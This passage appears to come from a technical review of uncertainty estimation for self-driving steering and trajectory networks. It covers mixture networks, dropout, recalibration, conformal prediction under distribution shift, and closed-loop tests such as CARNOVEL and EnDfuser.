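Hoffmann and Klein write in their summary that the IC-NLM performs best on point predictions, calibration and coverage, and that the mixture network does better only on the relation between variance and error. The summary combines results from two versions of the IC-NLM, as the horseshoe version has the most accurate predictions and the ridge version has the most accurate coverage. The relation between variance and error matters most for a warning system, so on this evidence anyone who wants the variance to trigger a handover would choose the mixture network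 first and the horseshoe IC-NLM second.

A likely reason for the mixture network's lead is that it learns the width of each density directly from the errors on similar images. The IC-NLM derives the width from the size of the image features and how common the predicted angle is, neither of which is necessarily related to error.

### How to read the plot of error against variance

Let $e_t$ be the steering error in frame $t$ and $v_t$ the predictive variance. For every threshold $\nu$, the plot shows the mean squared error of all frames whose variance lies below it:

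$$M(\nu)=\frac{\sum_t e_t^2\,\mathbf 1\{v_t<\nu\}}{\sum_t \mathbf 1\{v_t<\nu\}} .$$

Suppose four frames have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and squared errors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. As the threshold rises, the curve passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the same errors occur in the opposite order, the curve starts at 7 and falls through 6 and 5 to 4. Both curves end at the overall mean squared error, so only the earlier values show how well the variance ranks the errors. The plot is similar to an error-retention curve, but its horizontal axis shows the variance instead of the share of frames.

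Hoffmann and Klein describe the ideal as a straight line from the lower right corner to the upper left, with error growing linearly with variance. This is consistent only if the variance axis runs from right to left. If variance increased from left to right, the line would mean that the most certain predictions have the largest errors.

Even a perfect model, whose predicted variances all equal the true expected squared error, may not produce a straight line. For such a model, $M(\nu)$ is the average variance of the frames below the threshold, and it forms a straight line if the variances are spread evenly over their range. On a highway, most variances should be small and a few large. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 squared degrees, the curve flattens out, reaching 2.5 at a threshold of 6, 5.1 at 18 and 5.8 at 30. Closeness to a straight line therefore depends on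 the distribution of variances as well as the quality of the ranking.

The curve can also hide a useful alarm, because it averages over all frames below the threshold. Suppose the 1% of frames with the highest variance have a mean squared error of 100, and the other 99% have a mean squared error of 4.7, with no relation between variance and error among them. Errors in the top 1% are typically around 10°, so an alarm that flagged those frames would be valuable. But the curve would stay at about 4.7 almost to the end and then rise to 5.7, which would suggest that variance and error are barely related. A curve can also rise steadily because the variance separates errors of 1° from errors of 3°, even if the largest errors are scattered at random. The poor results for dropout and the ridge IC-NLM therefore make a good alarm unlikely but don't rule one out, and the mixture network's good result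 doesn't guarantee one.

The nearly flat curves for dropout and the ridge IC-NLM mean that the variance carries little information about the error in either direction. Hoffmann and Klein instead conclude from them that both models are "quite overconfident", but by their own definition an overconfident model gives low variance to wrong predictions, which would make the curve fall. The ridge IC-NLM's densities are also not too narrow overall, because its coverage is accurate.

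### What 187 large errors mean for an alarm

The main text of the paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. One could calculate both from the same pairs of errors and variances by choosing a limit for the error and a threshold for the alarm. The accuracy table does give the base rate of large errors, which determines how good an alarm would have to be.

The horseshoe IC-NLM misses by 5° or more in 1.79% of frames, which is about 187 out of 10,472. Take a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other frames. It raises 150 correct alarms and 514 false ones, so its precision is

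$$\frac{150}{150+514}\approx 23\% .$$

At 4.3 frames per second, a false alarm would occur every five seconds on average, counting neighbouring alarms separately. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could flag at most 1.5% of the acceptable frames. For 90% to be correct, it could flag at most 0.16%, or 17 frames.

Published detectors fall far short of this. At the alarm rates that Michelmore and colleagues reported for mutual information in 2018, a detector would raise about 2,900 false alarms on the highway frames and have a precision of 5%. The comparison is rough because they defined an unsafe prediction differently.

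Precision also depends on what counts as a large error. The horseshoe model's error is 2° or more in 17.3% of frames. A detector with the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate for these errors would have a precision of 77%, without being any better at separating large errors from small ones.

The 5° limit must refer to the angle of the steering wheel. Hoffmann and Klein write that most highway angles lie within ±15°, and front wheels turned by 15° would send a normal car round a circle with a radius of about 10 metres, which is impossible at highway speed. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel by 15° turns the front wheels by about 1°, so a 5° error turns them by about a third of a degree. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), an uncorrected error of that size would move the car sideways by about a metre in the first second and by almost four metres after two. A steering-wheel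 error of half a degree would move it by 10 centimetres in the first second. An error beyond the 5° limit is therefore worth catching if it persists.

The paper does not compare the mixture network's variance, as an alarm for large errors, with the simpler method of flagging every frame with a large predicted angle. Large errors may occur mainly in bends, where the predicted angle is also large. If so, the simpler method might work as well as the variance, and it would not need a density.

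### A fork and an unfamiliar lane pattern

Hoffmann and Klein also show the densities for two images. In one, the road divides, and the driver can keep straight or turn off to the right. Both versions of the IC-NLM put some probability on the second option, while dropout and the mixture network each produced a density with practically one peak. Hoffmann and Klein interpret this as a sign that those two models have a limited understanding of a lane that splits.

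The IC-NLM has only one peak before the conversion to degrees, but the shape of the angle distribution helps to explain how it could have two afterwards. A Laplace distribution with the same mean absolute angle, 2.16°, would have 21% of angles within half a degree of zero and a mean squared angle of 9.3. The always-straight model's results imply that the real figures are 33% and 14.6. The real distribution therefore has a sharper centre and longer tails than a Laplace distribution, and such a shape can give the IC-NLM a second peak beside the one near zero.

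The extra probability may not be a response to the fork, because the conversion to degrees is identical for every image and might produce a similar bulge on a stretch of road without an exit. Comparing the densities for the two roads would settle the question. A single peak is also not necessarily a mistake. If only 5% of the drivers in similar training frames took the exit, a correct density would have 95% of its probability in one place. The image also comes from the training set, so the example does not show what the models would predict at a fork outside it.

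Two peaks may matter less for road following than the example suggests. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) used a real car to test networks that give every possible steering angle a score, called its energy, and output the angle with the lowest energy. Such a network can represent several valid angles at once, but this did not improve driving on a task that was mostly road following.

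The other image comes from the uncleaned validation set and contains a lane pattern that was missing from the training data. All the models gave it a wide density, and the mixture network favoured no particular angle, as desired. But one selected image cannot show how often the models react this way, or how often they do so on ordinary roads. Dropout's variance, for example, was high on this image but had hardly any relation to the error across the validation frames. Hoffmann and Klein did not design the IC-NLM for unfamiliar images like this one, and in the abstract they claim its advantage in marginal calibration only for images like those in the training data.

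### Was the comparison fair to dropout?

The number of masks is unlikely to explain why dropout's intervals were unreliable, although Hoffmann and Klein consider 1,000 per image too few. If the true angle followed the same distribution as the outputs under random masks, an interval from the 50th to the 950th of 1,000 sorted outputs would contain it 89.9% of the time on average. The probability for a single image would vary by about one percentage point. More masks would make the intervals steadier but could not correct a wrong distribution.

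Missing observation noise is a more plausible cause, because the spread of predictions across dropout masks does not include it. The supplement to *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2020) adds the average noise variance to that spread. The main text of Hoffmann and Klein's paper does not mention adding noise to the dropout density, so it is unclear whether they did.

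Omitting the noise would have a large effect. Suppose the thinned networks' outputs had a standard deviation of 0.5° for every image. The 90% interval would then be the prediction plus or minus 0.8°. Dropout's errors are below 0.5° in 29% of frames and below 1° in 53%, so the interval would contain the recorded angle in between 29% and 53% of frames. Marginal calibration would also be worse, because the averaged density without noise is little more than the distribution of the predictions, which vary less than the recorded angles. Judging by the squared errors in the table, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 2.9°, compared with 3.8° for the recorded angles.

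Adding a constant noise variance of about 6 squared degrees would correct much of this but leave the ranking of the frames by variance unchanged. The doubt about fairness therefore applies much more to dropout's calibration results than to the weak relation between its variance and its errors. Only noise that varies with the image could improve the ranking, and the dropout network would need a variance output to predict that noise.

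Hoffmann and Klein took their dropout rates from Michelmore and colleagues, who had used them for simulator images. The size of the spread depends strongly on the rate, so rates chosen for the highway footage might have produced better intervals, and perhaps a better ranking too.

The paper also judges the mixture network somewhat harshly on speed. It counts the need to sample from many normal distributions as a drawback, but the density, mean and variance of a Gaussian mixture all have simple formulas. With weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and standard deviations $\sigma_k$, the variance is

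$$\sum_k\pi_k(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2)-\Bigl(\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k\Bigr)^2 .$$

An alarm that uses this variance needs one pass through the network and no sampling. The IC-NLM's density also has a closed form, but computing its mean and variance in degrees requires numerical integration for every image.

Dropout's weak performance extends beyond highway steering. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* compared it with ensembles on vision tasks and found that ensembles consistently gave more reliable and useful uncertainty estimates. The highway benchmark does not include an ensemble. Hoffmann and Klein point out that a car's hardware cannot always run enough networks in parallel, but small ensembles of PilotNet ran faster than dropout in tests by Grewal and colleagues.

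## Correcting prediction intervals after training

Dropout's prediction intervals were unreliable in the highway benchmark, and its variance was almost unrelated to the steering error. After training, engineers can correct the intervals using a calibration set of recorded frames that the network was not trained on. This rarely makes the variance better at identifying errors, because most methods apply the same correction to every frame.

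### One factor for every standard deviation

To correct standard deviations that are too small or too large, Levi and colleagues multiply all of them by one factor $s$ and leave the predicted angles unchanged. They choose the factor that gives the calibration frames the highest likelihood. For Gaussian densities with means $\mu_t$ and standard deviations $\sigma_t$, this means minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log(s\sigma_t)+\frac{(y_t-\mu_t)^2}{2s^2\sigma_t^2}\right],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s^2=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^2 .$$

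The factor is therefore the root-mean-square error, with each error measured in predicted standard deviations. Take five calibration frames:

| Frame | Predicted standard deviation | Error | Error in standard deviations | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5° | 2° | 4 | 1° |
| B | 1° | 1° | 1 | 2° |
| C | 1° | 1° | 1 | 2° |
| D | 2° | 2° | 1 | 4° |
| E | 3° | 3° | 1 | 6° |

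Here $s^2=(16+1+1+1+1)/5=4$, so the correction doubles every standard deviation but keeps the frames in the same order. Before the correction, an alarm with a threshold of 1.5° flags D and E. Afterward, it flags the same two frames if the threshold is also doubled, but also flags B and C if the threshold stays at 1.5°. A's error is as large as D's, and the network was most overconfident on A, but no threshold flags A without flagging all the other frames.

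### Relabelling the quantiles

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the predicted probabilities instead of the standard deviations:

1. For every calibration frame, compute $p_t=F_t(y_t)$, the position of the recorded angle within its predicted distribution.
2. For every level $p$, compute the share of frames with $p_t\le p$.
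3. Fit an increasing function $R$ to these shares.
4. For every new frame, replace the predicted distribution $F_t$ with $R(F_t)$.

If only 80 of 100 recorded angles lie below the predicted 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. Gaussian densities that are half as wide as they should be produce an error of about this size, and in that case the corrected 95% quantile is the original 99.95% quantile.

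On eight small datasets, recalibration reduced the average calibration error of an approximately Bayesian neural network from 0.125 to 0.030 and lowered the error on every dataset. It helped Bayesian linear regression on only six of them. Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibrated results only when there is enough independent data from a single, unchanging distribution.

The function $R$ can correct errors that scaling every interval by the same factor can't. Phan, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task*, applied the method to a network that draws boxes around the faces of cats and dogs. For one edge of the box, the 40% intervals contained about 20% of the true positions, while the 60% intervals contained about 80%. Widening all the intervals would have improved calibration at the 40% level but worsened it at the 60% level. Recalibration reduced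 the mean squared gap between predicted and actual coverage from 0.027 to 0.00027.

For a network with Gaussian densities, even this more flexible method leaves the ranking unchanged. The corrected distribution is

$$R\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It has the same shape for every frame and differs only in position and scale, so its width is still proportional to $\sigma_t$. The order can change if the shape of the density varies between frames, as in a mixture network, but $R$ still receives no new information from the image. Phan and colleagues recommend plotting variance against squared error before calibrating, because calibration will not give the desired result if the two are unrelated.

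### Split conformal prediction with 999 errors

Conformal prediction constructs intervals without a predictive density, so it also works with a plain PilotNet. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. With 999 calibration frames and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Set the 999 frames aside and train the network on the others.
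2. Compute the absolute steering error for each calibration frame.
3. Sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, $Q$. In general, the rank is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, which here is 0.9 × 1,000.
4. For each new image, output the predicted angle plus or minus $Q$.

The rank follows from a counting argument. The new frame's error brings the total to 1,000 errors. If the frames are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It lies within the interval if it is among the 900 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The argument holds even if the network is poor, but $Q$ is then larger.

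For exchangeable frames and errors without ties, the exact guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\bigl(y_{n+1}\in C(x_{n+1})\bigr)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $C(x_{n+1})$ is the interval for the new image. The probability averages over the choice of calibration frames as well as the new frame. Once a car has its 999 errors, its own long-run coverage may differ from 90%. If the errors are independent, this coverage has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, so 88% would not be unusual.

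If the 900th smallest error is 3°, every interval is 6° wide, whether the car is on a straight road or at a junction, so the width cannot be used to flag large errors.

### Intervals that vary with the image

Conformalised quantile regression, the method that Romano and colleagues propose, starts with a network that outputs two angles for each image, an estimated 5% quantile and an estimated 95% quantile. The network learns a quantile at level $a$ by minimising the pinball loss,

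$$\rho_a(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases}a\,(y-\hat y)&\text{if }y>\hat y,\\(1-a)(\hat y-y)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $a=0.95$, the loss is 0.95 for an output one degree too low and 0.05 for an output one degree too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 95% of the recorded angles lie below the output.

These raw intervals have no guarantee, and Romano and colleagues found that those from neural networks can contain far too few observations. They therefore compute a score for each calibration frame,

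$$E_t=\max\{\hat q_{\text{low}}(x_t)-y_t,\;y_t-\hat q_{\text{high}}(x_t)\}.$$

If the interval runs from 1° to 4° and the driver steers to 5°, the score is +1°, the distance outside the interval. If the driver steers to 3°, which is 1° inside the nearer endpoint, the score is −1°. As before, $Q$ is the 900th smallest of 999 scores, and the final interval runs from $\hat q_{\text{low}}-Q$ to $\hat q_{\text{high}}+Q$. A negative $Q$ narrows intervals that were too wide.

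Conformalised quantile regression has the same coverage guarantee as split conformal prediction, but its intervals can be much shorter. In a simulation in which the noise varied with the input, split conformal intervals had a width of 2.91 and covered 91.4% of observations. The intervals from conformalised quantile regression had an average width of 1.99 and covered 91.1%.

The correction adds $2Q$ to the width of every interval, so it again leaves the ranking of frames by width unchanged. The guarantee does not cover whether wide intervals coincide with large steering errors, which depends on the quantile network.

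### What 90% coverage can hide on the road

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable. At 30 frames a second, 999 frames cover 33 seconds of driving, perhaps a single bend in one kind of light. Shuffling the frames of a drive before splitting them puts near-identical frames in both the calibration and test sets. The measured coverage will then look right, but it applies only to that drive.

One remedy is to treat whole recordings as the exchangeable units. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) scores each recorded sequence by its largest weighted error, which gives a bound for the whole sequence. A simpler method is to add up the chances of a miss at every step, but 90% coverage of 20 steps together then requires 99.5% coverage at each step, which makes the intervals wide.

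Even with perfectly exchangeable frames, the guarantee is only an average. Suppose that 98% of frames are easy and 2% are hard. If the intervals cover 91.8% of the easy frames and none of the hard ones, the overall coverage is

$$0.98\times0.918+0.02\times0=0.90 .$$

The highway benchmark comes close to this case. The most accurate IC-NLM was within 5° of the driver's angle in 98.2% of frames, so the 900th of 999 sorted errors would almost certainly be below 5°. A split conformal interval with 90% coverage would then miss every error of 5° or more, the errors an alarm should detect.

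### Regression intervals under real distribution shift

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested what happens when new images differ from the calibration images. They trained networks to predict one number per image, as in steering, and used conformal calibration to bring every method to exactly 90% coverage on validation images. The table gives the coverage on test images for some of their datasets, in per cent. The ensembles have five members:

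| Task and shift | Conformal, constant width | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a chair, no shift | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Angle of a chair, wider range of angles | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Heart volume, relaxed instead of contracted | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
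| Size of skin lesions, new continent | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei, new hospital | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Area of buildings, new continent | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the real-world datasets. The Gaussian ensemble was the best method for heart volume, skin lesions and buildings but the worst for cell nuclei, so no method is a safe default. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that coverage guarantees "might just instill a false sense of security" if nobody checks the assumptions.

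The chair task is the closest to steering. Its training and validation images showed chairs at angles from 15° to 75°, which is two thirds of the 0° to 90° range in the test images. If the prediction intervals covered 90% of the true angles inside the narrower range and none outside it, overall coverage would be 60%. Four of the five methods came within about two percentage points of that. A steering network calibrated only on gentle bends could fail in the same way on sharp ones.

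Gustafsson and colleagues also had the Gaussian network reject images whose features were unlike those in the training set. On the shifted chairs, it rejected 34% of images, and coverage on the rest rose from 62% to 90%. Rejecting images with a high predicted variance raised coverage only to 65%. On heart volume, the feature-based test rejected 29% of images but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The researchers could not explain why detecting unfamiliar images worked almost perfectly on synthetic data but did little on real data.

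### Separate calibration for straight roads and bends

Group-wise calibration addresses the problem of easy and hard frames by computing a separate $Q$ for each group. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee if its frames are exchangeable. Because the corrections differ between groups, the method can also change which frames have the widest intervals, although the order by width within each group stays the same.

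The car must identify the group before it acts, for example from the curvature of the road on a map. Each group also needs enough calibration frames, at least nine for a finite 90% interval. The guarantee does not cover subgroups, such as wet bends within a group of all bends, or situations that no group represents.

Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car with four independently steered wheels. They predicted how far the car would stray sideways from its planned path if some of its steering or drive motors were damaged. They simulated 33,300 runs by combining 222 road segments from Braunschweig with 15 manoeuvres and ten states of damage, and used 4,000 runs for calibration and 4,000 for testing. The network's inputs were the manoeuvre, the road geometry and the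 damage, not camera images.

The coverage of the 90% intervals on the test runs was:

| Calibration | All runs | Straighter lanes | Lanes with tighter curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction for all runs | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate corrections | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Reuter and colleagues separated tighter curves from straighter lanes at a curve radius of about 333 metres. With a single correction for both groups, the intervals missed 15.2% of deviations in the tighter curves but 5.7% on the straighter lanes. Separate corrections removed this gap by making the intervals wider in the tighter curves and narrower elsewhere. Reuter and colleagues show the widths only in a plot and note that the intervals do not necessarily become narrower overall. They also used coverage on the test runs to choose their network, so the overall coverage of 90.6% is not an independent check.

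The researchers list the upper limits of the intervals for a lane change around a parked car at 50 km/h. Without damage, the car strayed by 0.19 to 0.27 metres, depending on how sharply it steered, and the predicted limits were 0.04 to 0.05 metres higher. With severe damage, the limits for all but the sharpest manoeuvre were 0.17 to 0.21 metres above the actual deviations. For the sharpest one, the predicted limit was 0.87 metres, but the lane left only 0.75 metres, so the system would have rejected the manoeuvre. The recorded deviation was 0.675 metres, but the researchers capped their measurements at that value, so the car may have strayed further. The interval thus widened in a risky situation, although results from a single road give little evidence of how often that happens.

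### Corrections that follow the outcomes

If conditions change during a drive, the calibration groups may no longer fit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the miss rate that the method aims for after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target miss rate of $\alpha=0.1$ and their step size of $\gamma=0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.0005. A larger step reacts faster but makes the widths fluctuate more.

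In tests on share prices, the adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed ones failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even without exchangeability:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1=0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 18,100 frames, about ten minutes at 30 frames a second, the miss rate must be within one percentage point of 10%. Over the first 1,000 frames, it could be as high as 28%.

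*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The guarantee allows the intervals to miss all the hard frames if those make up 2% of the drive. The intervals can also achieve coverage by becoming too wide to be useful. If they miss 23 frames in a row, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and the next interval contains every possible steering angle.

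A more basic problem with using this method in a self-driving car is that the update needs the correct steering angle after every prediction. That angle is available while a human drives and the network only makes predictions in the background, but when the network steers, there is no human steering angle to record.

### Known shifts and driving trajectories

Engineers who know how conditions will change can reweight the calibration errors in advance. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states that each error needs a weight equal to the probability density of its input under the new conditions divided by that under the old ones. If the share of hard frames rises from 2% to 20%, unweighted coverage in the earlier example falls to 0.8 × 0.918, or 73%. The correct weights, 10 for hard frames and 0.82 for easy ones, restore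 90% coverage overall, but coverage of the hard frames could still be as low as 50%. Estimating these ratios is difficult for camera images, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of scene that is missing from the calibration set.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests prediction regions on real driving data from nuScenes, using a simple forecast that each vehicle keeps its velocity. After calibration on vehicles driving straight ahead, the 90% regions contained only 66.9% of the positions of turning vehicles. A version that allows for the shift from straight driving to turning restored average coverage to 90.5%. Moving from Boston to Singapore made little difference, as the 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore. Adequate coverage does not make a region useful, since one that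 extends 24 metres from the predicted position includes several lanes.

A better forecast can reach the same coverage with smaller regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used conformal calibration to bring both an ensemble and a dropout network close to 95% coverage on highway trajectories, but the dropout network's regions were wider in the example shown.

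Calibration cannot correct a forecast of the wrong manoeuvre. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) calibrates intervals separately for different driving scenarios, and includes a case where the forecast goes straight on while the vehicle turns left. An interval centred on the straight path can include the turn only if it is wide enough to cover both. Similarly, for the obstacle that half of the drivers pass at −10° and half at +10°, a network that predicts 0° would need an interval of about ±11.3° for 90% coverage.

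## Uncertainty in systems that predict whole trajectories

A steering angle describes only what the car does now, so it can't show whether the car will fit through the gap ahead or reach it before another vehicle. Many newer end-to-end systems therefore predict a trajectory, a series of positions (waypoints) covering the next few seconds. A conventional controller then converts the waypoints into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can check a trajectory against the lane edges and other vehicles before the car follows it. A trajectory also includes speed, which a steering angle leaves out. But its predictive density is harder to describe, because even eight waypoints with two coordinates each make 16 numbers that depend on one another.

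### Likelihoods, weighted candidates and samples

One way to build a density over paths is to predict each position from the ones before it. If $s_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $y=(s_1,\dots,s_T)$ is the path, the likelihood given the sensor data $x$ is

$$q(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\bigl(s_t;\ \mu(s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},x),\ \Sigma(s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},x)\bigr).$$

Each factor has one peak, but their product can have several. At an obstacle that drivers pass on either side, the first position may lie slightly left or right of the centre, and the means for later positions can stay on that side, so the density has two branches after a few steps.

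Other systems give a probability to each path on a fixed list. VADv2, a planner from 2024, uses a list of 4,096 paths. Such a list makes measures like entropy easy to calculate, but the car can only follow paths on the list. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues tried a library of 64 paths in place of free optimisation. The library was 20 times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes, but it was useless in unfamiliar ones.

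Diffusion models, the newest of these approaches, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible path remains. Different noise gives a different path, so repeated runs produce samples from the density. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) points out that these samples come without probabilities or manoeuvre labels. Its model first assigns a probability to each of several distinct futures and then estimates the spread around each one.

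### Planning for the most pessimistic network

Filos and colleagues trained a deep ensemble in which every network $k$ outputs a likelihood $q_k(y\mid x)$, a measure of how plausible path $y$ would be for an expert driver. Their warning signal is the variance of the log-likelihoods across the ensemble:

$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[\log q_k(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

They also used the ensemble to choose the path. One version maximises the average log-likelihood, and the other maximises the lowest one, so that the most pessimistic network decides. An invented example with three networks and three paths shows the difference:

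| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −8 | −1 | −3.3 | −8 | 10.9 |
| B | −9 | −2 | −10 | −7 | −10 | 12.7 |
| C | −4 | −5 | −3 | −4 | −5 | 0.7 |

Averaging selects A, although network 2 gives it a density about 1,100 times lower than the others do. The pessimistic version selects C, which is not the most likely path under any network but is plausible under all of them. The networks disagree about the best path, but the alarm uses the variance of the selected path, so it would not go off for C, which is reasonable if C is safe.

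Having a choice of routes does not by itself raise this variance. If every network gives half of its probability to each side of the obstacle, they all assign the same likelihood to a left swerve, and $u$ is zero. A weakness of $u$ is that it depends strongly on how narrow the densities are. If two networks predict positions half a metre apart, their log-likelihoods at either position differ by 0.125 when both densities have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and by 12.5 when it is 0.1 metres. The same disagreement can therefore trigger the alarm on a road where drivers keep closely to one line, but not at a wide junction.

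### Driving success and detection on unfamiliar roads

To test driving under distribution shift, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from CARLA's autopilot in one town and then had to handle road layouts missing from the training data. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The success rates in per cent were:

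| Method | Unusual turns (70 drives) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) | Busy town (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network decides | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic network decides | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

Over all 270 drives, averaging succeeded 188 times and the pessimistic version 186 times, compared with about 142 for the single network. The ensemble clearly helped, but planning for the worst case was no better than averaging. The paper's headline success rate of 97.5% applies only to the hills. On roundabouts, even the best version failed in more than half the drives.

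There is much less evidence on detection. For each method, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They conclude that the ensemble's variance was a useful detector but the single network's negative log-likelihood was not. The paper supports this with a plot but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. It also defines a detection score, the correlation between infractions and uncertainty, but does not report its value. The higher success rates do not show that the variance detects errors, because an ensemble may drive better simply by averaging out the mistakes of single networks.

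In a further experiment, the autopilot provided a demonstration whenever the variance exceeded a threshold, and the car learned from it during the drive. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. Demonstrations at random moments might have helped too, so this is only indirect evidence that the variance exceeded the threshold at the right times.

### Error-retention curves for other vehicles' motion

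The Shifts dataset provides the detection figures that CARNOVEL lacks, but for a different task. Malinin and colleagues used 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. A model uses five seconds of object tracks and a detailed map to predict where another vehicle will go in the next five seconds. The training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

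The models output up to five paths, each with a confidence. Malinin and colleagues warn against scoring them by the confidence-weighted average distance from the true path, because a model would then score best at a T-junction by predicting that the vehicle goes straight on, where there is no road. They introduced a likelihood score that places a normal distribution around each predicted path. In their example with outcomes near −10 and +10, the score (lower is better) is about 1 for a model that predicts both outcomes and about 51 for one that predicts zero.

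They tested a simple recurrent network and a deep imitative model, the type that Filos and colleagues used. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as the negative average log-likelihood of its paths. Lower is better in the table's first three columns of numbers. The area for random order is half the average error.

| Model | Average error | Retention area, random order | Retention area, measured | AUROC for shifted scenes |
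|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 1 network | 67.9 | 34.0 | 12.9 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent, 5 networks | 65.2 | 32.6 | 10.6 | 0.52 |
| Imitative, 1 network | 55.6 | 27.8 | 14.3 | 0.52 |
| Imitative, 5 networks | 56.7 | 28.4 | 15.2 | 0.51 |

The uncertainty ranked errors well, with measured areas between 32% and 54% of those expected from a random order. The recurrent networks made larger errors but had smaller areas, so their ranking must be better. The same scores were almost useless for detecting a new city or rain. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the motion of other vehicles is so uncertain everywhere that this uncertainty hides the effect of a change in city or weather.

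A single network achieved most of the improvement over a random order, which suggests that the score mainly reflects how predictable a vehicle is rather than how much the networks disagree. Another version of the score, which subtracted the standard deviation between the networks to penalise disagreement, gave a slightly worse area of 10.9 with five recurrent networks.

The benchmark shows that likelihoods can rank errors in predicted paths. This may well also be true for a car's own planned path, but the size of the effect will probably differ, because much of the uncertainty about another vehicle comes from its unknown destination, whereas the car's own route is known. The benchmark is also open-loop, so a wrong prediction never changes the next scene or causes a crash.

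### Braking when sampled paths differ

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) tested path uncertainty in closed loop in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their diffusion planner for CARLA, EnDfuser, uses one network rather than an ensemble of networks. For every frame, it draws 128 two-second paths and follows one of them. The car brakes if the variance of the speeds implied by these paths exceeds a threshold.

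The main measure was the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. In the version that *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes, hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, so a car that completes 90% of its route with one such collision scores 54. LAV tests the planner in two towns that were not in its training data. Longest6 uses longer routes with denser traffic in the training towns.

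| Test | Braking rule | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | Off | 76.4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV | On | 78.1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Longest6 | Off | 62.6 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 | On | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

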